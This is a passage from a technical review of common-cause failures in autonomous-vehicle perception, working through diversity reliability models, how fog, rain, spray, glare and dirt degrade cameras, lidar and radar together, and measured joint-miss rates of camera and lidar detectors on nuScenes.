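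*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) paired old human-written programs from the same competition with programs by 14 language models. On one of three problems, human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time on those tests. In the Littlewood–Miller model, this kind of difference lowers the chance that both programs in a pair fail together.

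For that problem, Almeida and colleagues compared pairs whose members each failed once in 10,000 tests on average. Adding a second program reduced failures 168-fold in human pairs, about 3,300-fold in AI pairs and about 6,300-fold in mixed pairs. Independent failures would have given a 10,000-fold reduction. Some other groups of mixed pairs did better than independence would predict, which they call a rare instance of negative correlation. They distrust their most extreme result, a 2.9-million-fold improvement, because the human program supplied nearly all of the reliability. The mixed pairs are the best evidence so far that forced diversity can work, but they come from short contest problems, and the researchers could detect the benefit only because they had thousands of programs to test.

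### Fog in the role of a hard input

Hardware has an equivalent model. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, built on 1987 work by Hughes in which x is the operating environment and θ(x) is the probability that a component fails in it. For a sensor channel, x would include the weather, the distance to the pedestrian and how much of the pedestrian a parked van hides.

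A car's channels also receive different signals, unlike two programs that read the same input. In *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999) analyzed a plant with one protection channel that reads temperature and another that reads pressure. They assumed that the channels fail independently at each combination of temperature and pressure. Even so, the product rule need not hold overall, because temperature and pressure describe the same plant and so do not vary independently. A camera image and a lidar point cloud similarly describe the same street.

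Suppose that each of two sensors misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in clear air and one in 100 in dense fog. Fog is present on 1% of demands, and within each condition the sensors fail independently. The calculation is then:

- Each sensor's overall miss rate is 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.
- Independence predicts a joint miss rate of (1.1 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.
- The true joint miss rate is 0.99 × (10⁻⁵)² + 0.01 × (10⁻²)² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁶.

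Both sensors miss the same pedestrian about once in a million demands, about 80 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. All but about one in 10,000 of these joint misses happen in fog.

When most simultaneous misses happen in fog, the dependence ratio is roughly the product of the two sensors' shares of misses that occur in fog, divided by the share of demands in fog. Here that is 0.91 × 0.91 / 0.01, or 83. The milder fog in the earlier example caused only half of each sensor's misses, which gives 25. For given shares of misses, the ratio increases as fog becomes rarer, so a rare condition can make the independence calculation very wrong.

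The result changes with the second sensor. In each row below, the first sensor is the one just described.

| Second sensor | Its miss rate in clear air | Its miss rate in fog | Joint rate under independence | True joint rate | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 |
| Ten times better in fog | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 46 |
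| Unaffected by fog | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Better in fog than in clear air | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.17 |

The sensor that fog does not affect misses as many pedestrians overall as the first sensor, but pairing the two makes joint misses 83 times rarer than pairing two sensors that fog affects equally. The unaffected sensor is equally likely to miss a pedestrian with or without fog, so the covariance between the two sensors' miss probabilities is zero however badly fog affects the other sensor. One such sensor is therefore enough to make the joint miss probability the product of the two individual probabilities.

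The sensor in the second row is ten times better in fog than the first sensor, which makes the joint miss rate ten times lower. But half of the second sensor's misses still happen in fog, and assuming independence still underestimates the joint rate by a factor of 46. The last row, where the covariance is negative, might describe a sensor whose main weakness is low sun, which dazzles it only in clear air.

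These figures assume that the sensors fail independently in fog, which is optimistic because some pedestrians in fog are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of them are so close that neither sensor ever misses one, and each sensor misses 2% of the other half. Each sensor still misses 1% of pedestrians in fog, but the joint miss rate doubles to two in a million. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat the joint failure rate calculated from classes of demand as the lowest a developer may claim. The true rate is probably higher, because difficulty usually varies within each class.

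### How far the software result applies to perception

Separately written programs share a specification and the misconceptions of the people who read it. Sensors observe the same scene, and neural networks often share training data. For any two channels, whatever causes them to fail, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance between their failures.

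In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the extra term cannot be negative, because both versions have the same difficulty function. A camera and a lidar have different difficulty functions, so their covariance could be positive or negative. Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to have different weaknesses than programs written in different languages. Darkness makes pedestrians hard for a camera to see but not for a lidar, which supplies its own light. However, a pedestrian behind a van is hidden from both. The covariance depends on how often each situation occurs and how often it causes each sensor to miss a pedestrian.

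The models also assume that channels fail independently once x is fixed. This is plausible for random noise in two separate sensors, provided that x includes everything in the scene that matters. But a voltage drop or a calibration error can disable both sensors in any scene. The models can account for such faults only if x also includes the condition of the car.

If neural networks learn from one fixed dataset that contains no wheelchair users, wheelchair users are hard inputs for all of them. Training a network again from a different random starting point is like drawing another program from the same pool, and does not make those inputs easier.

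The alternative is to treat the dataset as random too. Suppose half of the datasets a company might collect lack wheelchair users, and a network trained on one of these misses 20% of wheelchair users, while other networks miss none. Two networks with separately collected data would both miss a wheelchair user 1% of the time on average (0.1 × 0.1). Two networks with the same data would do so 2% of the time (half of 0.2 × 0.2). Separate data therefore helps, but wheelchair users remain harder to detect than other pedestrians, so failures across all pedestrians are still not independent.

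Another doubtful assumption is that developers choose versions at random. A carmaker selects one camera system and one lidar system and installs that pair in every car. An average over all the systems it might have chosen is weak evidence about the pair it did choose. Eckhardt and Lee acknowledged that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, even though pairs from the same population do not on average. A carmaker could have such a pair, but it would need evidence from that pair to show this.

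The difficulty function θ(x) is easier to estimate for networks than for programs. The 2001 review considered it practically impossible to estimate for a new program, because that would take many separately written versions. But a developer can train many networks by the same process and count how many miss a given pedestrian. The fraction that miss estimates θ(x) for that pedestrian under that developer's process and dataset, but not under someone else's.

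Ghosts do not fit the model easily, because in the model a demand exists before any channel responds to it. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes a measure that counts shared errors object by object. For each image, it pools the real objects with everything that any detector reports falsely, and calculates the fraction of the pool that every detector gets wrong. This is better than counting whole images, where one missed dog would cancel out every correct detection. But ghosts can lower the measured shared error. If an image contains two pedestrians and both detectors miss the same one, the shared error is one half. If one detector also reports two ghosts, the pool grows to four and the shared error falls to a quarter, although both detectors still miss that pedestrian. A safety calculation therefore needs separate counts for misses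 and ghosts.

Finally, the models assume a known profile of inputs, but a car's profile changes with the region and the season. If fog were present on 5% of demands instead of 1%, the joint miss rate in the first fog example would rise fivefold, to five in a million. The dependence ratio would still fall from 83 to 19, because the rate expected under independence would rise even more. A lower ratio therefore does not mean a safer car, and a ratio measured in one city is unreliable in another. Miss rates for each condition are easier to apply elsewhere, as long as the fog is equally dense in both places.

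A developer can change the profile by excluding dense fog from the **operational design domain**, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. In the example, excluding all dense fog would reduce the joint miss rate from one in a million to one in ten billion. But if the car failed to recognize 1% of the fog and drove on, the joint miss rate would be about one in 100 million, a hundred times higher than in clear air.

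## How fog, glare, spray and dirt affect cameras, lidar and radar at once

The fog examples used invented miss rates. Finding real ones requires measuring both how much each condition degrades each sensor and how often the degraded sensors miss the same object. Researchers have measured the first far more than the second.

*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) rates the effect of each condition on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or complete failure). A rating of 3 means errors up to 30% of the time.

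| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (under 4 mm per hour) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm per hour) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dense smoke or mist (visibility under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Snow | 2–3 | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt on the sensor's cover | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These are a survey's judgements rather than measurements, but chamber and road tests mostly show the same pattern. Fog and smoke degrade the camera and lidar together but affect radar much less, so it is an overstatement to say that all three sensors fail in fog.

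### Fog

Fog droplets are about 1 to 40 micrometres across and scatter light. The extinction coefficient, α, measures how quickly this scattering weakens a beam. After d metres, a fraction exp(−αd) of the light is left.

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used this coefficient to add fog to camera and lidar data from simulated drives. For the camera, they calculated the brightness I of each pixel as

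I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−αd).

J is the object's brightness in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog itself, which scatters daylight into the lens. Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = t(J − A). Fog therefore multiplies the contrast between an object and its background by t, so a distant pedestrian fades into the background.

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, on the way to the pedestrian and on the way back, so the fraction left is exp(−2αd), the square of the fraction that reaches the camera.

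Panwar and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is about 3/α, and a visibility of 50 m corresponds to an α of 0.06 per metre. In such fog, the two sensors lose signal as follows:

| Distance to the object | Contrast left for the camera | Laser light left for the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% |
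| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

One coefficient determines both losses, so thicker fog worsens both at once. The coefficient depends only slightly on wavelength. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, used a formula that gives a value about 2% lower for a typical lidar laser than for green light. The definition of visibility can cause larger errors. Possenti and colleagues use a 2% contrast threshold, which gives the same fog a visibility of 65 m.

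A lidar can still detect objects when very little of its light remains. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (October 2026) analyzed two recordings from real drives in heavy fog and estimated an extinction coefficient of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 14 m. The lidar's estimated detection range was still 17 to 19 m, a distance at which only about 0.04% of the laser light remains, according to calculation. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar result from a weather-chamber test, in which a lidar could detect a person 13 m away at a visibility of 17 m, though with very few points.

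Other lidars perform worse in fog. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites a finding that a lidar returned no points beyond 20 m when visibility was 50 m, although about 9% of the light should survive the round trip to that distance. Laser power, target reflectivity and processing software could all explain the gap, so the range of one lidar in fog is poor evidence of another's.

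Fog also causes lidar ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there. Droplets reflect some of the laser light straight back. If this echo is stronger than the one from a pedestrian, the lidar records a point in the fog and none on the pedestrian, so the same pulse contributes to both a ghost and a missed detection.

Fog has little effect on radar because radar waves are about 4 mm long, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet. Particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little of the wave, and the scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. Lidar wavelengths, at 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres, are similar to the size of the smallest droplets, which scatter them strongly. Panwar and colleagues therefore left their radar data unchanged. They found that adding radar improved camera–lidar detection in every density of fog, but this result is partly due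 to that choice.

*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) compared all three sensors in a chamber test in which a white Audi drove towards a fixed stand from 20 m away, in fog with a visibility of about 8 m. The number of lidar points on the ground fell from about 14,000 to 2,000, and droplets produced a ring of false points around the sensor. A camera network reached its usual confidence only when the car was close. Radar kept detecting the car, with slightly fewer points than in dry air.

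Weihmayr and colleagues tested a lidar and a radar, but no camera, at the same test centre, with a pedestrian dummy at eight distances between 3 and 44 m. Fog with a visibility of 6 or 20 m reduced the lidar's performance far more than the radar's.

Fog can also make a camera or lidar network fail when the signal is still usable, because foggy data differ from the clear-weather data the network was trained on. Panwar and colleagues found that training on several densities of fog improved detection, so developers can reduce this part of the problem without changing the sensors.

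### Rain and snow

Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, close to the wavelength of radar, so radar loses the advantage it has in fog. Zhang and colleagues estimate that radar loses about 10 decibels per kilometre in rain of 25 mm per hour, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. The formulas that Weihmayr and colleagues started from give about 11 for radar and 9 for lidar. If a car is 50 m away, the radar's signal travels 100 m there and back and loses about a fifth of its strength. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, a lidar loses about 260 decibels per kilometre.

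Rain between the car and the object is a minor problem, at least for radar. Drops close to the sensor matter more because they return echoes of their own. In the chamber test by Sezgin and colleagues, raindrops caused radar detections up to 5 m away at 16 mm per hour and up to 11 m away at 98 mm per hour. The lidar also detected drops at very short distances. Both sensors can therefore produce false detections in the same few metres in front of the car, and a rule that requires two channels to agree would not reliably filter them out. Sezgin and colleagues did not count how often the false detections coincided.

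Filtering helps only partly. Weihmayr and colleagues used a radar that kept only recurring detections, but the heaviest rain still added points up to 15 m away.

Rain causes misses mainly in the lidar and the camera. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that rain of 45 mm per hour shortens a lidar's recognition distance by about 30%. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts a lidar's chance of detecting distant objects in heavy rain below 50%. Water on the lens affects the camera more than rain in the air does. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single drop on the lens can make the image useless. Rain in a test chamber hardly lowered the confidence of Sezgin and colleagues' camera network by day.

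Chamber rain is an imperfect substitute for natural rain. Most lidars record the water from the sprinklers as vertical columns, which exaggerates their ghost detections. Rain above 50 mm per hour is rare even in the tropics, so results at 98 mm per hour describe an extreme.

Snow degrades lidar the most. Zhang and colleagues describe tests in Finland and Sweden in which snow swirling behind a leading car left empty areas in the lidar data ahead of and behind the test car. Falling snow weakens radar signals only mildly, by about 6 decibels per kilometre at a snowfall rate of 10 mm per hour. Wet snow weakens the signal more than dry snow because it contains more liquid water, which absorbs radar waves.

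Snow is a greater threat to all three sensors when it sticks to them than when it is in the air. Flakes melt on a camera's window and can refreeze into an opaque layer. Water drops on a lidar's window can reduce its signal by a quarter to a half. Possenti and colleagues note that snow and ice on a radome, the plastic cover in front of a radar, absorb the signal and shift the antenna's tuned frequency. Slush coating the front of a car is therefore one of the most plausible ways for weather to disable all three sensors at once. The snow measurements above come from one sensor at a time, so they do not show how often this happens.

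### Road spray

Spray needs only a wet road and another vehicle. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (Walz, Bijelic and colleagues, 2021) reports that roads in Europe and North America are wet enough for spray about 100 times a year, while dense fog occurs about 12 times. Spray may therefore cause more joint failures than fog, even if each episode lasts only seconds.

Walz and colleagues fitted a car with a water tank and nozzles, and had it overtake and cut in front of a test car. The test car had a camera behind the windscreen, two lidars on the roof and a radar in the grille. When the spraying car was 10 km/h faster, its spray blocked the camera's view for 3 to 4 seconds, despite the wipers. At 60 km/h, the test car covers 50 to 67 m in that time. A speed difference of 20 km/h shortened the blockage to about a second.

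They also parked the spraying car 10 m ahead and ran detection networks on the camera and lidar data. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that missed objects and ghost detections both lower. In clear conditions, every score was 1.0 except for the camera facing brake lights at night, which scored 0.94.

| Sensor | Condition | Average precision in spray |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Day, wipers on | 0.71 |
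| Camera | Day, wipers off | almost 0 |
| Camera | Night, wipers on | 0.29 |
| Camera | Night, wipers on, brake lights ahead | 0.04 |
| Lidar with a spinning housing | Coarse spray | 1.0 |
| Lidar with a spinning housing | Fine spray | 0.96 |
| Lidar with a fixed housing | Coarse spray | 0.91 |
| Lidar with a fixed housing | Fine spray | 0.18 |

Even with the wipers on, the camera almost always failed at night when the car ahead had its brake lights on, because droplets scattered the light across the image. Detecting that car matters most when it is braking. A safety calculation that uses the camera's average miss rate in spray would therefore underestimate how often the camera fails in this situation.

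The two lidars came from the same manufacturer and used the same wavelength, but they failed in opposite ways. One spun its whole housing, which flung the water off. Its network kept detecting the car ahead but also detected nonexistent objects in the plume, which stretched up to 22 m behind the spraying car at 100 km/h. The other lidar could not clean itself, and fine droplets formed a film on its cover. Its average number of points fell from 2,015 to 128, so its network mostly missed the car.

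The camera and the second lidar can both lose a car at the same time, which is a common-cause failure on one demand. Pairing the camera with the first lidar would avoid most of those joint misses. Calling cameras and lidar "diverse" is therefore too coarse, since the result here depended on the lidar's housing.

The radar detected the spraying car throughout, although Walz and colleagues judged this only by inspecting the data. Their networks are several years old, so the exact scores matter less now. Newer networks could tolerate more blur and clutter, but they cannot detect a car from lidar data when hardly any of the points fall on the car.

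*SemanticSpray++* (2024) provides labelled camera, lidar and radar data from a car that followed a small car or a van on a wet road at 50 to 130 km/h. Because the labels cover all three sensors in the same scenes, a researcher could run a detector on each sensor's data and count the objects that the detectors miss together.

### Low sun

A camera pixel can register only so much light. When the sun or its reflection saturates a pixel, the reading is the same whatever lies in that direction, so a pedestrian there disappears from the image. Light that scatters inside the lens also lowers contrast in the rest of the image. In some *SemanticSpray++* images, sunlight reflecting off the wet road overexposed parts of the frame so badly that the car ahead was no longer visible.

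Sunlight interferes with lidar because it includes the laser's infrared wavelength. The receiver detects brief pulses at that wavelength and filters out most others, but some sunlight still gets through and adds a fluctuating background. A strong echo still stands out, but the receiver may miss a weak one from a distant or dark object. Raising the detection threshold to suppress false points makes such misses more likely.

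Zhang and colleagues show lidar data, recorded in a chamber, with points missing from a large area around a 6,000-watt lamp. Even so, they rate the effect of strong light at 2 for lidar, compared with 5 for the camera. The two sensors are most likely to miss the same pedestrian when the person is far away and almost directly in line with the sun. The lidar should still detect most other objects while the sun dazzles the camera. Sunlight has a negligible effect on radar.

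### Dirt and shared equipment

Mud, dust and insects can block a sensor in any weather. Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which an even layer of dust on a lidar reduced its maximum range by 75%. Dirt can also affect radar. In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) explain that damp dust is a particular problem because it sticks to a vertical cover better than water alone does.

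Where the sensors are mounted affects how likely they are to get dirty together. The camera, lidars and radar on the car that Walz and colleagues tested were in three separate places, so one splash of mud would be unlikely to cover them all. A single splash could cover both a camera and a lidar if a carmaker put them behind neighbouring windows.

A shared cleaning system can make different types of sensors fail together. The camera in the spray test was nearly useless without wipers, and the lidar with the fixed housing needed a cleaning system but had none. If one tank and one pump wash both sensors, an empty tank or a frozen hose disables both when they most need washing. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* recommends that a car continuously estimate the state of its cleaning system and use that estimate when calculating risk.

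A knock can shift a sensor without damaging it. If a bracket turns by one degree, the sensor misplaces a pedestrian 50 m away by about 0.9 m, which could make the pedestrian appear to be outside the car's path. Monitoring software may detect the mismatch if only the camera moves, because its detections no longer line up with the lidar's. If the camera and the lidar share the bracket, they move together and still agree, so comparing them doesn't expose the error. The two frozen vanes near Perpignan similarly agreed on a wrong value.

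Errors in timing have a similar effect. Possenti and colleagues simulate delays of up to 0.8 seconds for camera and lidar and 2 seconds for radar. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 m in 2 seconds. A fault in one sensor's clock makes its data disagree with the other sensors' data, but if all the sensors share the faulty clock, their data may still agree while the car places every moving object where it was a moment ago.

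Losing a shared power supply is the most complete common-cause failure because it stops every sensor. It is also among the easiest to notice, and a car with a backup supply can still brake to a stop. A camera that keeps repeating its last good image is more dangerous because the data look normal.

Fusion software is another shared point of failure. If a late-fusion program discards an object that both the camera and the lidar reported, the system misses it, however independent the two channels are. The calculation must therefore include a separate failure probability for the software, which can exceed the sensors' joint miss rate.

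### The fault taxonomy and its compound faults

Possenti and colleagues published the broadest list of such causes in November 2026. Their taxonomy sorts sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and compound ("synergistic") faults, and lists the sensors each fault can affect. Fog affects the camera and the lidar. Faults that can affect all three sensors include rain, snow and ice, airborne dust or smoke, dirt on the cover, water in the housing, misalignment and timing errors.

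An entry for all three sensors describes a common-cause failure only if one event affects several of them. Water can leak into any of the sensors, for example, but a worn seal on the camera does not let water into the radar. Several sensors could leak together if their seals had aged at the same rate and workers hosed down the car.

Compound faults arise when two causes act at once. The taxonomy lists six:

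| Combination | Sensors affected | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Broken lens and condensation | Camera | Moisture enters the crack and distorts the image |
| Scanning fault and fog | Lidar | Blind spots that change from moment to moment |
| Heat-warped housing and reflected radar waves | Radar | Ghosts that vary with temperature |
| Misalignment and fog | Camera and lidar | Their data can no longer be matched |
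| Timing error and reflected radar waves | Camera and radar | Duplicate objects |
| Calibration drift and interference from other sensors | Lidar and radar | Errors in position together with false signals |

None of the six disables all three sensors, and half affect only one. They matter to the independence argument because two moderate faults together can do more harm than a safety analysis of each fault alone would predict. A car can tolerate misalignment while it has plenty of distant landmarks to check its sensors against, but fog hides those landmarks and can make an existing misalignment harder to detect.

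Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations from their list of single faults, not from fleet observations, so the table supplies hypotheses to test but no failure rates. Their free software for adding faults to recorded data processes the camera, lidar and radar data separately and adds at most one type of fault to a frame. To study slush on all three sensors, a tester would have to schedule matching faults in all three recordings, and would therefore have to assume how strongly the faults depend on each other.

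Possenti and colleagues write that independence holds reasonably well for isolated environmental conditions but breaks down for software, calibration and compound faults. Their example is sunlight, which blinds a camera while a radar keeps working. They are right about that pair, but fog degrades both camera and lidar, as their own taxonomy shows. Their point about calibration is stronger, because a misaligned sensor can pass all its own health checks and still feed the fusion software wrong data.

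### When degraded sensors miss the same object

Whether a degraded sensor has failed depends on what the car needs from it, which depends on the car's speed. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h and 10 m from 30 km/h. The lidar range of 17 to 19 m that Lee estimated is therefore long enough at 30 km/h but too short at 50 km/h. By slowing down, the car can turn a joint failure back into degradation, provided it detects that its sensing range has shrunk.

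Software usually removes fog echoes from lidar data as noise, but Lee's method uses them to calculate how far the lidar can still detect objects. On recorded drives, the calculation predicted the distance of first detection to within about 2 m on average. It also partly checks the camera, because the same extinction coefficient determines the contrast of its images.

Two sensors can also fail in the same hour without missing the same object. During an evening drive, sun glare may hide a cyclist from the camera, and spray may later hide a van from the lidar. If a log records only whether each sensor was degraded during the drive, the two misses would look like a joint failure, even though one sensor worked each time. Calculating the rate of joint failures requires a record of which channels detected each object.

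Fog makes joint misses more likely than one might estimate from such a log, because distance makes objects harder for both sensors to detect. Suppose that in one fog bank the camera detects every pedestrian within 14 m and none beyond, and the lidar does the same at 18 m. Both then miss everyone beyond 18 m. The camera adds no coverage to the lidar's, so the pair misses exactly as many pedestrians as the lidar alone.

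Real limits are less sharp. A pedestrian in dark clothing may return too little laser light at a distance where someone in a pale coat is easy to detect. Dark clothing can also hide that pedestrian from the camera at night, which would make both sensors miss the pedestrian at the same time more often. Backlighting mainly affects the camera. The chamber tests cannot settle whether camera and lidar err differently in fog, though developers can argue from such differences that they do. Sezgin and colleagues recorded all three sensors at once but published a separate average for each, so a reader cannot tell whether the camera and the lidar missed the car in the same frames.

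### What radar can do alone

If fog defeats both camera and lidar, the safety of the car depends on what its radar can do without them. Radar detects large metal objects such as cars well, but has difficulty telling neighbouring objects apart. Walz and colleagues list the angular resolution of the sensors on their test car, from which the width of the smallest distinguishable detail at 50 m follows:

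| Sensor | Angular resolution | Width at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.02° | 2 cm |
| Lidar | 0.09° to 0.3° | 8 to 26 cm |
| Radar, long-range mode | 1° | 87 cm |

A pedestrian standing half a metre from a parked van may merge with it in the radar data. The van returns a much stronger echo, so the radar can detect an obstacle at the roadside but miss the person about to step out.

Radar has even more trouble with stationary objects, because it separates a moving car from its surroundings by speed, and a person standing in the road has the same speed as the road, the barriers and the signs. Sezgin and colleagues used a radar that did not move, and in their data everything stationary fell into one cluster around zero speed. The software merged nearby raindrops into that cluster. If a developer filters out stationary echoes to stop the car from braking for signs and bridges, the filter can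 also remove the pedestrian.

Radar can detect a stationary pedestrian dummy through dense fog, as Weihmayr and colleagues showed. But their test hall held few other objects, and they counted one recurring radar point as a detection, while requiring ten points for lidar. One point shows that something is there, but not whether it is a person or a drain cover. A car on a street would stop constantly if it braked for every such point, and would miss pedestrians if it ignored them.

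Newer imaging radars also measure height, which helps separate a bridge from a car beneath it. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a survey of these sensors, describes a system that compares radar and lidar data to detect when the lidar has degraded, then uses radar echoes from stationary objects to track the vehicle's movement. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) applies a similar idea in smoke-filled tunnels, but still describes lidar as valuable for its finer detail. Both systems use radar to locate the vehicle, which is easier than detecting a pedestrian because many echoes contribute to one estimate and losing a few does little harm.

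In fog, radar can support a safety claim about detecting moving cars much better than one about detecting a person standing beside a parked van. Fog may barely affect its chance of missing a moving car, which would make those misses nearly independent of the camera's and the lidar's. Fog may also add little to its chance of missing the pedestrian, but that chance may already be high in clear air. If the misses are independent, radar's miss rate can correctly be multiplied by the rate at which the camera and lidar both miss. But if radar misses half of these pedestrians, for example, adding it only halves the number that the car overlooks.

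## How often camera and lidar detectors miss the same object

To count joint misses, researchers have to run separate detectors on the same scenes and compare both outputs with a list of the objects present. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) did this for cameras and lidar in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They concentrated on objects that only one detector found, because they wanted to tell fusion networks which sensor to trust in which place, but their counts also show how often both detectors missed the same object.

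The main analysis used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in which human annotators have drawn a box around each object. The camera detector (StreamPETR) and the lidar detector (TransFusion-L), both published research networks, each processed 6,019 frames on its own. A detector counted as finding an object if it reported a matching box with a confidence of at least 0.3. Two boxes matched if their overlap, seen from above, was more than 30% of the total area they covered together.

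The frames contained 187,544 labelled objects.

| | Lidar found it | Lidar missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera found it | 37.8% | 8.6% | 46.4% |
| Camera missed it | 22.4% | 31.2% | 53.6% |
| Total | 60.2% | 39.8% | 100% |

Cao and colleagues did not calculate how often the detectors would both miss an object if their misses were independent, but their figures allow it. Independent detectors would both miss 0.536 × 0.398, or 21.3%, of the objects. These detectors both missed 31.2%, which gives a dependence ratio of about 1.5 and a failure correlation of about 0.40. The lidar detector missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed, but only 19% of those that the camera detector found.

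### How much of the dependence comes from distance

Distant objects are harder for both sensors to detect, so distance should account for some of the joint misses. In the table below, the joint miss rates come from the study, and the other figures are calculated from its counts.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Dependence ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
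| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 1.2 | 0.51 |

Within 10 m, the lidar missed 28% of the objects that the camera missed, compared with 16% of all objects at that distance.

As distance grows, the correlation rises but the dependence ratio falls. This happens because the ratio has a ceiling. Two detectors cannot both miss more objects than the better one misses, so the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two miss rates. Beyond 50 m the camera misses 77% of objects, and the ceiling is 1.3. Within 10 m it is 5.3. If a and b are the two miss rates, the exact relation is

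dependence ratio = 1 + ρ √[(1 − a)(1 − b) / (ab)].

The square root is 4.9 within 10 m and 0.43 beyond 50 m, so a given correlation raises the ratio by about eleven times as much at close range.

A ratio of 1.5 therefore does not imply a low ratio for detectors that rarely fail. If two detectors each missed one nearby object in 10,000 and their correlation were still 0.16, they would miss the same object about 1,600 times as often as independence predicts. The nuScenes counts cannot show whether the correlation would stay that high, but it fell from band to band as misses became rarer.

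We can use the same table to estimate how much distance affects the overall result. The overall rates are averages over the four distance bands, which implies that the bands contain roughly 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects, from nearest to farthest. If the detectors were independent within each band, about 23.6% of all objects would be missed by both. Distance therefore explains about 2.3 of the 9.9 percentage points by which joint misses exceed the prediction when it is divided into these four bands. Narrower bands would explain more, since these are wide enough to put an object at 11 m in the same band as one at 29 m.

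Most of the dependence must come from other properties of the scene, such as how much of an object is hidden. Cao and colleagues trained a program to predict which detectors would find an object from its distance, direction, size, class and visibility, and from the number of lidar points on it. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The program scored 0.81 for objects that neither detector found and 0.45 for objects that only the camera found. Joint misses were the easiest outcome to predict, as one would expect if some objects are hard for both sensors. For example, both detectors missed 82% of the distant pedestrians with few lidar points, and this group accounted for about a tenth of all joint misses.

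Some materials can also make an object hard for both sensors to detect, because cameras and lidar both depend on light. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, a structured search for ways each sensor can go wrong, lists transparency and reflections among the shared risks. The nuScenes counts have no separate category for glass or mirrored surfaces.

### Pedestrians, cars and trucks

| Class | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Dependence ratio | Correlation |
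|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| Truck | 50.6% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 14.8% | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| Pedestrian | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| Traffic cone | 53.0% | 55.5% | 38.7% | 29.4% | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Bicycle | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 1.2 | 0.31 |

Both detectors miss pedestrians more often than cars, but a smaller share of their pedestrian misses coincide. The camera found 27% of the pedestrians that the lidar missed, compared with 19% of the cars and 10% of the trucks. A pedestrian 20 m away may return too few laser points for the lidar network to detect but cover enough pixels for the camera network. A truck returns plenty of points unless something blocks the lidar's view, and the same obstruction probably blocks the camera's view too.

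*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) also suggests that camera and lidar detectors miss pedestrians for partly different reasons. In its comparison of several camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes, distance reduced success more for the camera detectors. Lidar results depended more on the pedestrians themselves, and lidar detectors found moving pedestrians more often than stationary ones.

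These class figures combine all distances. A braking system in town depends most on the camera and lidar detecting pedestrians within about 30 m, but Cao and colleagues published no four-way counts for pedestrians at that range.

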